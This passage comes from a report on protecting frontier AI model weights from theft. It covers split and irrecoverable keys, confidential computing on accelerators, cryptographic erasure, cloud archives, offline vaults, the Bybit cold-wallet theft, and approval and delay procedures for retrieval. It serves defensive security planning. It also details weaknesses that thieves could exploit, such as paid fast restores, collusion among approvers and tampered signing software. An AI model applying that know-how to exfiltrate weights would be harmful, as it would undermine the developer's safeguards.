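| Takes over the storage administrator's account | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Has the file and bribes one person with control of the key | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Controls a server while it loads the model | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

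A split key has to be reassembled on some computer, and malware there could copy it, so the holders should enter their shares directly into an HSM. Splitting is too slow for production servers, which restart at all hours, when gathering three people would cause a delay, so their keys have to be available automatically. It works better for backups, old checkpoints and retired models, which people seldom open. For these, the developer can also require approval of each retrieval, which a later section covers.

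### Encrypted copies that a thief already has

The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, shows how an attacker can get around encryption by targeting an employee. According to RAND, the attackers exploited a flaw in software on an employee's personal computer, installed a program that recorded the employee's keystrokes, and used the captured password to reach sensitive LastPass material. RAND says the breach exposed vast numbers of users' passwords.

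Password stores typically encrypt each customer's data with a key derived from a password the customer chose. A login page can lock an account after ten wrong guesses, but a thief who has copied the encrypted data can guess as many times as he likes on his own computer. RAND cites a finding that 54% of all passwords are among the 10 million most common. At 10,000 guesses a second, a thief could try all 10 million in under 17 minutes. Ordinary password rules do little to prevent this, since they allow "Password1", which has more than eight characters, a capital letter and a number.

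Guessing a random key is hopeless by comparison. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A thief who could test a billion billion of them a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one. Faster computers would not change this much. If guessing speed doubled every two years, twenty years of progress would be equivalent to shortening the key by 10 bits.

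A developer should therefore have the HSM generate its keys at random and never derive them from a password. RAND's benchmark for SL2 is a little loose here, because it specifies 256-bit encryption but gives a key generated from a password as one acceptable example, and such a key is only as hard to guess as the password. Passwords still control who can log in to the key service, where the developer can limit guesses and require a second proof of identity.

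Changing the master key does not protect a copy that has already been stolen. The developer can rewrap the data key of every file it still has, but the stolen copy includes the old wrapped key, which the old master key can still decrypt. Developers therefore have to guard old master keys for as long as the files those keys protected are sensitive, or destroy the keys once they no longer need them.

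Quantum computers add to the risk from stolen copies, which a thief may keep for years. A large one, if anybody builds it, would at most halve the effective length of the key that encrypts the file, so a 256-bit key would still be as strong as a 128-bit key is now. The greater weakness is in systems that wrap data keys with older public-key methods such as RSA, which let any machine encrypt a file without contacting the HSM. A large quantum computer could break those methods completely, so a thief might store the file with its wrapped key and wait. Wrapping the data key with a symmetric master key, as in the steps above, or with newer public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers avoids this problem. Most models will probably have lost their value to thieves long before then, so the risk is greater for private data than for a model's abilities.

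### Weights in use

Chips can't yet run a large model on encrypted weights at a practical speed, so a server has to decrypt them first. The decrypted weights initially appear in the memory of the host, the ordinary computer that controls the accelerators (the specialised chips that do most of the calculation). They then cross a connection to the accelerators and stay in the accelerators' memory for as long as the model runs. An intruder who controls a production server could read the weights in any of these places.

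Confidential computing narrows this gap. The processor creates a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, so an administrator who takes over the host would find only encrypted memory. The hardware can also prove what is running inside by signing a fingerprint of the software that the enclave loaded, which is called attestation. Anyone can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer. Attestation fits well with envelope encryption because the key service can withhold a data key unless the fingerprint matches software that the developer has approved.

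RAND includes confidential computing in its SL4 benchmark. In 2024 it acknowledged that the technology might not be ready for production use on accelerators, but reported an overwhelming consensus among its experts that it was important. RAND wants the enclave to generate the key for the weights and be the only place that stores it. The enclave should run only audited code that can return the model's answers but can't output the weights or the key. Because only the enclave holds the key, the encrypted copy becomes unreadable if the enclave's hardware fails, so the developer also needs a master file stored elsewhere and encrypted under a different key.

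How much an enclave covers depends on the accelerator. NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data travelling between the host's processor and the accelerator, but according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) it leaves the accelerator's own memory unencrypted. The NVLink connections between H100s are also unprotected, so secure traffic between the chips has to go through the host. This is a serious handicap for a trillion-weight model spread over 25 chips. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the accelerator's memory and the NVLink connections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected throughout their time on the processor, on the connections and in the accelerator's memory.

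That claim holds under NVIDIA's assumptions, which cover fewer attacks than a developer facing a state would want. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, notes that NVIDIA does not try to defend against sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its memory. Many enclaves on ordinary processors have a similar limit. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers gave up resistance to physical attack to make enclaves fast. Their memory encryption can cover terabytes, but it always turns the same data into the same scrambled output. In an attack called TEE.Fail, a device placed on the memory connection lets the attacker recognise repeated values.

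Attestation doesn't solve this, because it identifies the chip and its software but not where the machine is or who has physical access to it. A developer that rents machines has to assess the cloud company's premises and staff separately. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against network intruders than against a technician with tools and a few hours alone with the machine.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out what accelerators would need to resist the most capable states. The document is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from AI companies. They object that Blackwell still relies on an enclave in the host's processor to isolate its memory and verify its code, so a flaw in that enclave could expose the accelerator too. In their design, the weights arrive at the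 accelerator encrypted, and the accelerator itself shuts the host out of its memory before decrypting them. A separate secure element on the accelerator stores the keys out of the host's reach. Because the weights must be unencrypted during the calculation, the draft also requires tamper protection around the computing cores. This protection might erase the data if someone tries to open the chip.

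The draft identifies another gap that encryption alone can't close. An intruder who controls the host may be able to combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights, and current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in two approaches. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the host's processor from the trusted part of the system and verifies the order of tasks. The other restricts the accelerator to a fixed set of operations verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. A developer could do this without the chip maker's help, but the software would be more complicated. New hardware features take years to develop, so developers that want them by 2028 or 2029, the task force's target, need to influence chip designs now.

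RAND's proposal for SL5 goes further by applying the idea of an HSM to the model itself. An ordinary HSM protects a key but has to release the data key, and the weights are then decrypted outside the device. RAND's device would store the weights as well as the key, run the model inside a tamperproof case and have no function for outputting the weights. It would allow some fine-tuning within hardware-enforced limits. In the July 2026 agenda *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module" of this kind eighth in importance, and confidential computing fourth. The ranking is not quite independent support for RAND's idea, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both the agenda and RAND's study.

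RAND knew of no working example in 2024, and building one would be difficult. An HSM stores only small keys, whereas this device would have to hold terabytes and exchange data with many others at high speed. RAND also leaves open how developers could copy weights between devices, or keep them synchronised during training, without creating a way to extract them.

### Deleting data by destroying the key

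Encryption also lets a developer delete copies that it can't find, through a method called cryptographic erasure. If every copy of a file is encrypted and the developer destroys every copy of the key, nobody can read the file. In the earlier example, nightly backups preserved an evaluation copy for up to 90 days after a test team deleted it. If the team had encrypted the copy before the first backup, destroying the key would have made all the backups unreadable on the day of the deletion.

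NIST, the American standards agency, accepts cryptographic erasure in SP 800-88, its guidance on removing data from storage equipment. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current version, Revision 2, which replaced the 2014 version on 26 September 2025. It refers readers to outside standards for most other methods, but keeps and expands its own guidelines for cryptographic erasure (NIST, 2025). These cover more types of key than before, describe how to wipe the keys themselves, and clarify when the method may be acceptable for keys that are managed externally. Externally managed keys are harder to deal with because a developer whose cloud company manages the key can't easily confirm that the company has destroyed every copy.

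Destroying a key doesn't securely erase a file if any copy of the key survives. Copies easily survive under envelope encryption, because the wrapped data key is stored with the file and included in every backup of it. Erasing the plain data key achieves nothing while the HSM still has the master key that can unwrap those copies. Destroying the master key works, but it also makes every other file that depends on it unreadable. To erase one model without losing the rest, the developer needs a separate master key for each model, or for each group of files it expects to delete together. An HSM can easily manage that many keys, but the developer has to make this choice before encrypting the files.

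Administrators also back up keys by copying HSMs in case one breaks, and a cloud key service may hold a deleted key for some days in case the customer deleted it by mistake. The developer should treat the model as still present until every copy of the key is gone. Destroying the key also has no effect on decrypted copies of the model, such as one in a researcher's cache folder, or on a thief who took the key beforehand. Cryptographic erasure is very useful for backups and lost disks, but it doesn't replace searching for stray copies.

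### When the developer loses the key

Cryptographic erasure works because encrypted data can't be read without its key, so losing a key by accident can destroy a model. The previous section estimated that keeping three copies, each with a 2% chance of destruction a year, reduces the chance of losing the model to 0.0008%. If all three depend on one master key and there is a 1% chance of losing that key, the total rises to about 1%. The developer can avoid this by using a different key for each copy, but then a thief needs only one of the three keys and the copy it opens.

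RAND's SL5 benchmark includes what RAND calls an irrecoverable key policy. The policy rules out "break glass" access and every other way to recover a key or reach the weights without it, because a thief could use them too. If the key is lost, the data are therefore lost as well.

Splitting the key can satisfy this policy without making the model so easy to lose. If any three of five holders can use the key, two of them can lose their shares without harm. This isn't a back door, because the shares are the normal means of access and no other exists. Suppose that in a given year each key or share has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost, all independently:

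| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the developer loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders, each with the full key | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| Five holders, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Five holders, all five needed | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The three-of-five arrangement is far better than a single key on both counts. However, the numbers are invented, and holders who work in the same office or use the same brand of device may well lose their shares together. The developer should therefore spread the shares across different places and types of storage.

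Once a developer has split the key, it has little to gain from a separate recovery route. If a model would cost $90 million to retrain, a 0.12% yearly chance of losing it means an expected loss of about $100,000 a year, which is the most that a perfect recovery route could save. If theft would do $1 billion of damage, the route would be worth having only if it added less than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft. A route that lets one department decrypt everything would probably add more than that.

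The case for irrecoverable keys is strongest for a new model. Its theft would do the most harm, and if the key to the stored master is lost, engineers can probably recover the weights from a production server, unless the servers use hardware that can't output them. The case is weaker for a retired model, because the encrypted file may be the last copy and a thief would gain much less from it now that free models have caught up. A developer could reasonably keep a recovery route for old models, such as a sealed spare key held by an outside custodian, and have none for its latest.

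Either way, the developer has to check regularly that the keys still work. If a device holding a share fails, or the share's holder leaves the company, there is no visible problem until someone needs that share, and by then two others may also be missing. A yearly test in which the holders open a small encrypted file would reveal most such losses while enough shares remain to make a new set.

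## Archive tiers, offline media and isolated vaults

Developers usually keep encrypted spare checkpoints in cold storage, but the term has two meanings. Cloud companies use it for cheap storage of data that customers rarely read, while security staff use it for storage that an intruder in the live systems cannot reach. An intruder can still reach the first kind, because a cloud company will return an archived file to any account with permission to request it, including one the intruder has taken over.

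### Cloud archive tiers

An archive tier has a low monthly price for storage and a higher price for reading. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells three such classes under the name S3 Glacier. The S3 Glacier figures below come from AWS's *Understanding S3 Glacier storage classes for long-term data storage* and *Understanding archive retrieval options*. The other figures come from Microsoft and Google Cloud.

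| Archive class | Ordinary wait | Wait with the paid fast option | Minimum storage charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Glacier Instant Retrieval | Milliseconds | Not needed | 90 days |
| Amazon Glacier Flexible Retrieval | 3–5 hours, or 5–12 for bulk requests | 1–5 minutes for files under 250 MB | 90 days |
| Amazon Glacier Deep Archive | Up to 12 hours, or 48 for bulk requests | None on sale | 180 days |
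| Azure archive tier | Up to 15 hours for files under 10 GB | Possibly under 1 hour for files under 10 GB | 180 days |
| Google Archive | Milliseconds | Not needed | 365 days |

A storage class's name doesn't reliably indicate how quickly its data can be read. Google's Archive class has the longest minimum billing period, but its data is available without a wait. Google Cloud advertised that customers read it through the same interface as their everyday files, with no separate retrieval process. Moving a checkpoint there, or into Amazon's Instant Retrieval class, saves money but doesn't make it harder to steal.

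The slower classes have a retrieval step. With Flexible Retrieval and Deep Archive, the customer requests a restore, waits, and then downloads a temporary copy, which AWS deletes after the number of days set in the request. In Azure, the customer either moves the file to a faster tier or copies it to a new file, which can be in a different storage account in the same region. Copying leaves the archived original unchanged, so a developer that checks only whether its archive is intact will not notice a theft.

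### Who can shorten the wait

The person who makes the request chooses the retrieval speed and, according to AWS's *Restoring an archived object*, can upgrade a slow request already under way. For large files in Flexible Retrieval, the fast option runs at up to 300 megabytes a second. At that rate, the 2 TB model would take 1 hour 51 minutes to retrieve, and the 4-bit version 28 minutes.

AWS also sells reserved capacity, so that it doesn't turn fast requests away at busy times. The account that makes the request buys this capacity, even if another account owns the file. A thief who has given his own account permission to restore the model could therefore buy it himself. Someone stealing a model that cost $90 million to train would probably pay to avoid the wait.

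Deep Archive is somewhat better because it has no fast retrieval option. But AWS gives typical retrieval times, not a guaranteed minimum, so the file could arrive sooner. A twelve-hour wait also helps little unless somebody notices the request and can stop it. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, a customer can speed up a restore but can't cancel it. Microsoft also warns that moving a file out of Azure's archive tier can't be cancelled. The defender would have to withdraw the thief's permission to read the restored copy before it was ready. The next section covers waits that the developer enforces itself.

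Azure restricts retrieval speed more tightly, though Microsoft presents this as a technical limit. Each storage account can retrieve only 10 gibibytes (10.7 GB) an hour with the fast option. At that rate, the 2 TB model would take nearly eight days and the 4-bit version just under two. Ordinary requests might be quicker, but the 15-hour figure applies to single files under 10 GB, and Microsoft warns customers with large volumes to expect longer. The limit would also delay a developer that urgently needed its only backup, and developers could not count on Microsoft to keep it in place.

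Amazon's slower archive tiers require a separate permission to restore a file. AWS's *RestoreObject* explains that the storage owner has this permission by default and can grant it to others. Someone with a stolen password that only allows reading therefore can't open an archived file. If the developer gives the restore permission to only two or three people, the archive is safer than ordinary storage when a researcher's account is stolen. An intruder who takes over the owner's account can still restore and read the files.

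### The cost of deleting early

Minimum storage periods weaken the financial incentive to delete data early. Customers can delete an archived file at any time, but they pay for the rest of the period. If a customer deletes a file from Azure's archive after 45 days, Microsoft charges a fee equal to the remaining 135 days of storage.

The early-deletion fee is trivial for a single model but can be substantial for a large archive. Google's Archive class cost $0.0012 per gigabyte a month at its launch, according to SiliconANGLE. Prices may have changed since, but at that rate a 2 TB model costs $2.40 a month, and deleting it on the first day would cost about $29. If a developer put all 30,240 TB of hourly checkpoints from the earlier example into this class and deleted them after 90 days, the fee for the remaining 275 days would be about $328,000. That is under 0.4% of a $90 million training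 run, but a manager may well prefer to keep the files for the full year rather than pay for storage that is no longer used. Developers can avoid this problem by thinning out checkpoints before they archive them.

Paying the fee doesn't always get rid of the file either. If a developer has switched on Azure's recovery period for deleted files, Microsoft treats an archived file as deleted only when that period ends. Until then, someone with enough control of the account could bring it back.

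### Separate accounts and isolated vaults

Several kinds of storage keep copies out of reach of an intruder in the live systems, and some isolate them more strongly than others. The table shows how a copy enters and leaves each kind, and how the developer can check that it is still good.

| Arrangement | Way in | Way out | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud account | Live account sends the file, or backup account fetches it | Backup administrator copies it to an agreed destination | Recalculate the hash |
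| Isolated backup vault | Backup service copies it | Vault's owner, or an account with shared access, restores it | Restore a test copy |
| Disk or tape on a shelf | Operator writes it, disconnects it and locks it away | Operator carries it to a reader | Read it back and recalculate the hash |
| Air-gapped room | Courier brings an encrypted disk | Courier takes one away under supervision | Load the model and run test questions |

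A separate backup account with its own administrators keeps a thief who has taken over the live storage account from reaching the backup, provided the two accounts don't share a login system. The developer has to decide which account does the copying. If the backup account fetches the files, it needs permission to read the live weights, so an intruder there can reach them too. If the live account sends the files, an intruder there can fill the backup with junk or a damaged model. Sending is better for secrecy, as long as the live account can add new files but can't read, replace or delete old ones. Neither arrangement protects against an intruder in the cloud company's own systems, who might reach both accounts, which is a good reason to encrypt the files before uploading them.

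An administrator can check an encrypted copy without the key by hashing the encrypted file on arrival and again later. In the slower archive tiers, each check requires retrieving the file. A matching hash proves that the file has not changed since the first hash, but the model could have been damaged before then, or the key lost since.

AWS sells a more isolated product called a logically air-gapped vault, though customers reach it over a network, so it has no air gap in the usual sense. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, AWS holds the backups in its own account, encrypts them, and prevents anyone from deleting them during a retention period of at least seven days. An intruder who wipes the developer's account therefore can't destroy them.

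The vault offers much less protection against theft, because the account that owns it can restore from it, and so can any account the owner shares it with. AWS describes a ransomware attack in which the intruder gets root access, the highest level of control, to the customer's backup account. The backups survive, but the customer can't get to them. AWS's solution is to have a team of approvers who can authorise recovery through another account. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends managing the team from a second organisation, so that an intruder in the first can't tamper with it.

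These approvals give the customer a second way to recover its data. As AWS describes them, they don't restrict ordinary restores by the vault's owner, so the intruder with root access could presumably restore the data. The developer can make this harder by encrypting the vault with a key that it keeps in another account. AWS recommends using a key that AWS owns instead, which avoids the risk that the customer loses its own key in an emergency but also means that a thief doesn't have to obtain that key.

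### Disks and tapes on a shelf

An attacker who works only over a network cannot reach a disconnected copy, even with all the developer's passwords. The operator encrypts the file, writes it to a disk or tape, reads it back to check the hash, and locks it away. At 250 megabytes a second, writing the 2 TB model takes about 2 hours 13 minutes, and a 14 TB checkpoint takes over 15 hours. The file should be encrypted on a different machine from the one that writes the disk, because the writing machine is often connected to a network, and malware on it could copy whatever passes through.

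Large organisations often keep their tapes in a library, a cabinet in which a robot loads any tape that the software requests. An intruder who controls the software can also request tapes, so a tape counts as offline only when someone has taken it out of the library.

Keeping disks offline adds the risk that a burglar, a courier or an employee with a key to the cabinet will steal one. Encryption deals with most of this risk, as long as the decryption key is stored and transported separately from the disk. Regular counts and numbered seals help reveal a theft, although a patient insider might copy a disk and put it back.

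Disks also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer keeps copies of a model on two disks, and each disk has a 5% chance of failing each year, independently of the other. If nobody checks them for five years, the chance that both have failed is 5.1%. If someone tests them every year and replaces any that have failed, the chance of losing the model in that time falls to 1.2%. However, each test takes a disk out of the vault, so testing every week would give up much of the benefit of storing it offline. The tester should check the encrypted file without having the key.

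Tapes kept in a cool, dry room can last for decades, but the drives that read them may not last as long. New drives generally read tapes from only one or two generations back, so the developer has to keep an old drive working or copy the data to new tapes every few years. The weights are also of little use without software that can read their format and run the model. The developer should therefore archive the code and a description of the architecture as well, encrypted under a separate key so that a thief who obtains one key can't decrypt both the weights and the code.

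### Air-gapped rooms

Researchers can't use a model stored on an offline disk until someone connects the disk to a computer. In an air-gapped room, staff can load the model, study it and test it for dangerous abilities on computers with no outside network connection. RAND includes isolated weight storage in its SL4 benchmark. For SL5, it asks for a completely isolated network for all copies except those that serve customers, with rules that would stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. It also asks for supervision of everyone who enters, because an employee could carry data out on a disk.

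*Security Architecture Overview*, a summary of a proposed SL5 design, extends isolation from a single room to a network of several sites, joined by encrypted links and cut off from everything else. The weights stay on separate groups of machines, each inside a single building, and a physical bandwidth limit restricts how fast data can leave each group. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted disks.

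For the 0.5 TB version of the model to take a year to leak out, a limit of this kind would have to be about 16 kilobytes a second, or roughly 4,000 tokens of text a second. A research team could comfortably read a model's answers within that limit, but the proposal acknowledges that training one model across several buildings may be infeasible. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits in general. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

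An air-gapped room still needs software updates and test data, and an attacker can hide malware in them. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably crossed the plant's air gap on a USB drive. Air gaps are a better defence against theft than against sabotage, because malware that sabotages equipment only has to get in, whereas malware that steals a model also has to get half a terabyte out.

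Working on an isolated network is slow and awkward. Staff can't look things up online or work from home, and outside specialists can't log in to fix a fault. RAND's SL5 benchmark would forbid connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to debug a critical problem in production. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which greatly reduce productivity and collaboration, and RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

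### Write-once storage

Write-once storage, also called immutable storage, prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file for a set time. This helps protect model weights from extortionists who may want to destroy them and saboteurs who may want to alter them. It does not stop theft, because anyone with permission to read a locked file can still copy it.

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two lock modes. In compliance mode, no user, including the root user, can delete the file or shorten the lock, and the only way to delete the file early is to delete the whole AWS account. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. AWS's web console sends the override automatically, so these users can delete locked files there without taking any extra step. A governance lock therefore gives little protection against an intruder who has taken over a senior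 administrator's account.

Compliance mode suits the master file, which the developer least wants to lose, but it is a poor choice for anything the developer may have to delete, such as user records or a researcher's spare copy. Anyone with permission to set a lock can also extend it, so a careless employee or an intruder could force the developer to keep a file for years. AWS lets customers cap the length of locks, and it makes sense to set the cap before locking anything.

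Locked files can also survive a deletion that appears to work. Object Lock requires AWS to keep old versions of each file. If a user deletes a locked file without specifying a version, AWS reports success and adds a marker that hides the file, but the locked version remains in storage. A developer that relies on the success message could remove a checkpoint from its inventory while a complete copy still exists.

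A short lock that the developer keeps renewing avoids most of these problems. If software resets a 30-day lock every week, an intruder who disables the renewals still has to wait at least 23 days to delete the file, and the developer never has to wait more than 30. Before locking the file, the developer should encrypt it with a key it controls, since destroying the key would make the locked copy unreadable. Someone should also check beforehand that the model loads properly, because the lock would preserve a damaged file too.

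### Cold wallets and the Bybit theft

Cryptocurrency exchanges have more experience than AI developers in protecting valuable data from determined thieves by keeping it offline. Anyone who has the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet can transfer its coins by signing a transaction, which is a short calculation with the key. To pay customers quickly, exchanges keep a small share of their coins in hot wallets, whose keys are on online computers. They keep the rest in cold wallets, whose keys stay on offline devices, and often require several people to sign each transfer.

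On 21 February 2025, the exchange Bybit lost ether and related tokens worth about $1.5 billion while making a routine transfer out of a cold wallet. The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose web software Bybit used to prepare its transfers. They altered the software so that Bybit's signers saw an ordinary payment on their screens but approved an instruction that replaced the program controlling the wallet. This let the attackers empty it. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

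The attackers succeeded without stealing the signers' keys because every signer relied on the same false description of the transaction. Cold storage protected the keys, and requiring several signers would have stopped one dishonest employee, but neither measure prevented this attack. A developer faces a similar risk when it retrieves a checkpoint from a vault. The people who approve the request may see a transfer to the research cluster while altered software sends the file elsewhere, or an intruder may already control the machine that decrypts it.

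The risk of theft therefore rises with how often a file leaves the vault. If each retrieval had a 0.1% chance of going wrong in this way, a checkpoint fetched every week would have a 5.1% chance of being stolen over a year, compared with 0.2% for one fetched twice. A vault adds little protection for a file in weekly use, which would be better kept in an air-gapped room where researchers can use it without taking it out.

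Model weights are harder to secure than cryptocurrency in some ways. A wallet's key can sign a transaction without leaving its device, but weights have to be loaded in full onto the chips that run the model. RAND's proposed module, which would run a model inside a sealed case, is meant to remove this difference. Theft of weights is also harder to detect. Stolen coins disappear from the owner's wallet, and anyone can follow them on a public ledger. Bybit knew of its loss the same day, whereas a developer still has its weights after someone copies them and may never find out.

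A cryptocurrency exchange can also divide its money, so if it keeps 95% of its coins in cold wallets, a thief who empties the hot wallet gets 5%. A developer needs the whole model in production to serve customers, so keeping the backups in a vault does not reduce what a thief could take from production. Offline storage is most valuable for models that have no production copy, such as a new model before release, a version without trained refusals, or a retired model.

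The size of model weights gives AI developers an advantage over cryptocurrency exchanges, because a thief has to move at least half a terabyte, whereas the Bybit thieves needed just one transaction. Developers can also keep a spare copy of the weights in a second vault, so they can make retrieval from the first one slow.

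## Retrieval delays, approvals and alerts

A retrieval delay protects a stored model only if someone uses the time to catch a theft. The delays in cloud archives are often easy to shorten, and nobody has to review a request during the wait. To benefit from a delay, a developer has to enforce its own and make sure that people see each request and can stop it.

### From request to expiry

Suppose a researcher wants to compare the finished trillion-weight model with the checkpoint from before its safety training, which the developer keeps encrypted in a vault. A careful retrieval might go like this:

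1. On Monday morning, the researcher files a request that names the exact file, her purpose, the machine that will receive the file, and the date when she will have finished with it.
2. The vault's software picks five approvers from outside her team. Each reads the request and votes, and three have to agree.
3. The software also alerts people who have no vote, such as the security officer on duty and the checkpoint's named owner. It messages the researcher too, by a route other than her work account, in case someone else is using that account.
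4. When the third approval arrives, a 48-hour timer starts. Until it runs out, any of the five approvers, or anyone who received the alert, can cancel the retrieval alone.
5. On Wednesday, the vault releases the encrypted file. The key service gives the data key to the machine named in the request, once that machine has proved its identity.
6. Two weeks later, the machine deletes the file and the key. If the researcher still needs them, she has to make a new request.

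When a request includes a purpose, the approvers can check whether the project exists, whether it needs this checkpoint and whether the named machine belongs to it. AWS's *Requester tasks* shows that the requester's comment is optional in the approval feature for AWS's isolated backup vaults, so a developer that uses the feature should make the comment compulsory under its own rules.

The wait should apply to the key as well as the file. A customer can't cancel a restore from a cloud archive once it has begun, but the developer's own key service can keep the data key encrypted until the wait ends, so a file that arrives early can't be read before then. The key service should also use its own clock, so that an intruder can't end the wait by changing the time on another machine.

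Anyone who can shorten the wait can defeat it, so a change to its length should take at least as long to come into effect as the wait itself. For SL4, RAND similarly recommends a gap of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the code through which people use the weights and putting it into effect. Otherwise an intruder who controlled several employees' machines could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. RAND sets no fixed wait for retrieving a copy, but for SL3 it asks security staff to review any sensitive action first, and accepts that this may cause a significant delay.

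The expiry date limits how long the extra copy is exposed. If researchers retrieve five checkpoints a year and keep each for two weeks, the copies spend a combined 70 days outside the vault, compared with 1,825 days if all five stay on the researchers' machines for a year.

### Choosing the approvers

Multi-party approval means an action goes ahead only when several named people have each authorised it. At SL3, RAND requires it for every deliberate copy of the full weights. The approvers must include a senior executive, such as the head of information security, and they agree in advance how many copies to make. RAND would allow no more than 20 people to make copies. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that two people must authorise access to its model weights.

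Thiergart and colleagues want at least one of the people who approve an operation on the weights to come from the most heavily vetted tier of staff. They consider a second person particularly important because private companies have limited ability to screen employees against sophisticated adversaries. A developer can enforce approval by more than one person with software that counts votes or with a split key. The software is easier to run, but its administrator may be able to change the count. A split key avoids this risk because it doesn't rely on a count.

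Who can cancel a request matters more than how many approvals it needs. Suppose five approvers each have an independent 30% chance of missing what is wrong with a malicious request. If three approvals are enough and nobody can object afterwards, the request succeeds whenever at least three of them miss the problem, which is 16.3% of the time. If any of the five can cancel during the wait, it succeeds only when all five miss it, which is 0.24% of the time. The wait gives the two approvers whose votes were not needed time to read the request, but the lower figure holds only if they do.

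This calculation is too favourable if the approvers influence each other. Someone who sees that two colleagues have already agreed may check less carefully, so the software should hide the votes until everyone has voted. Giving everyone a veto also holds up more honest requests. If each approver wrongly objects to 2% of them, 9.6% will receive at least one objection. That would be about 19 a year for a developer with 200 retrievals a year, and about one every two years for a developer with five retrievals a year.

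Collusion is harder if the requester can't choose the approvers. Suppose the approvers come from a pool of 20 people, three of whom work for the thief. A thief who can name the approvers gets all three votes, but if the software draws five names at random, the chance that all three accomplices are among them is 0.9%. Thiergart and colleagues include NIST's advice to consider rotating approval duties for this reason. A random draw is safer than a published rota, because accomplices could check the rota for a week when they are all on duty.

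AWS (2025) introduced multi-party approval to prevent anyone from making critical changes alone. Requester, administrator and approver are separate roles, and AWS recommends that each person hold only one. According to AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?*, an administrator's changes to the approval team take effect only if the team approves them, so an administrator can't fill it with accomplices unnoticed.

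Since May 2026, each approver must also enter a six-digit code when voting, which AWS sends by email (AWS, 2026). AWS announces requests by email too, so an intruder in an approver's mailbox would receive both the notice and the code, but would still need the approver's login. The procedure AWS describes has no further wait after the deciding vote, which is a larger gap in protection against theft. A wait would inconvenience customers who use the feature as AWS intended, to recover quickly from an attack.

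### When a delay can stop a theft

A delay works only if the thief goes through the retrieval procedure and the alert reaches someone he doesn't control. That person then has to recognise that something is wrong and cancel the retrieval before the vault releases the file. The table shows how these conditions apply to four kinds of thief.

| Thief | Must he use the procedure? | Does someone independent hear of it? | Can they tell it is wrong? | Can they cancel in time? |
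|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder using a researcher's account | Yes, unless he can reach a copy in use | Yes, unless he controls the alerts | Usually, since the researcher made no request | Yes, if someone is on duty |
| Dishonest employee | Only if he has no other access | Yes | Often not, since his project may be real | Yes, but only before release |
| Colluding approvers | Yes | Yes, if the alert goes outside the group | Only by checking facts that the group didn't supply | Yes, if the group can't overrule them |
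| Thief who waits for a legitimate retrieval | No, he uses someone else's request | Yes, but about an honest request | No | No, since nobody has a reason to |

Delays work best against outside intruders. The researcher whose account the intruder is using knows she didn't request the file, so the procedure also sends her an alert. It has to reach her outside her work account, because the intruder could delete it there. These rules don't affect an intruder who finds the weights on a production server, because he doesn't need to request them from the vault.

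A dishonest employee who works on a project can truthfully request a checkpoint that the project needs, for the right machine, and then steal the file after it arrives. An approver who knows him may have more to go on than the request itself. RAND cites an American defence study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. The study covers only employees who were caught, so it may overstate how often colleagues notice. It still suggests that the alert should go to somebody who works near the requester, as well as to a security officer who has never met him.

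When approvers collude, everyone else sees a request with a plausible purpose and a full set of approvals. They can recognise the theft only if they check the request independently, such as by comparing it with the project's budget or phoning the project's manager. They also need the authority to stop a request that senior people have approved. A junior security officer is unlikely to cancel a retrieval signed by an executive if he could be fired for a mistake, so the developer should make clear that nobody will be blamed for cancelling one by mistake.

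A delay doesn't stop a thief who waits for a legitimate retrieval, as the Bybit thieves waited for a routine transfer. Approvals don't stop the thief either, because the request is legitimate and the approvers are right to grant it. Protection then depends on the security of the machine that receives the file, how soon the copy expires, and how rarely the developer retrieves anything from the vault.

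Shops and banks use time-delay safes on a similar principle, but a robber has to wait in the building, where each minute raises his risk of arrest. A thief with a stolen password can wait at home, and the delay puts him at no extra risk unless someone acts on the alert. Some cryptocurrency services are a closer parallel, since they hold a withdrawal for a day or two and notify the account's owner, who knows at once whether he asked for it. A researcher would also know if an intruder had made a request from his account, but no one can be that sure about a request from a dishonest colleague. Success rates for time-delay safes or cryptocurrency withdrawals would therefore be a poor guide to how well a delay protects model weights.

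### The race between copying and noticing

Without a delay, the thief needs very little time. At 10 gigabits a second, copying the 2 TB model takes

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. Suppose that in each hour after the request there is a 10% chance that somebody notices the theft and stops it, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance of stopping it in time is then 1 − 0.9ᵗ, where *t* is the wait plus the 0.44 hours of copying.

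| Enforced wait | Chance of stopping the theft |
|---|---|
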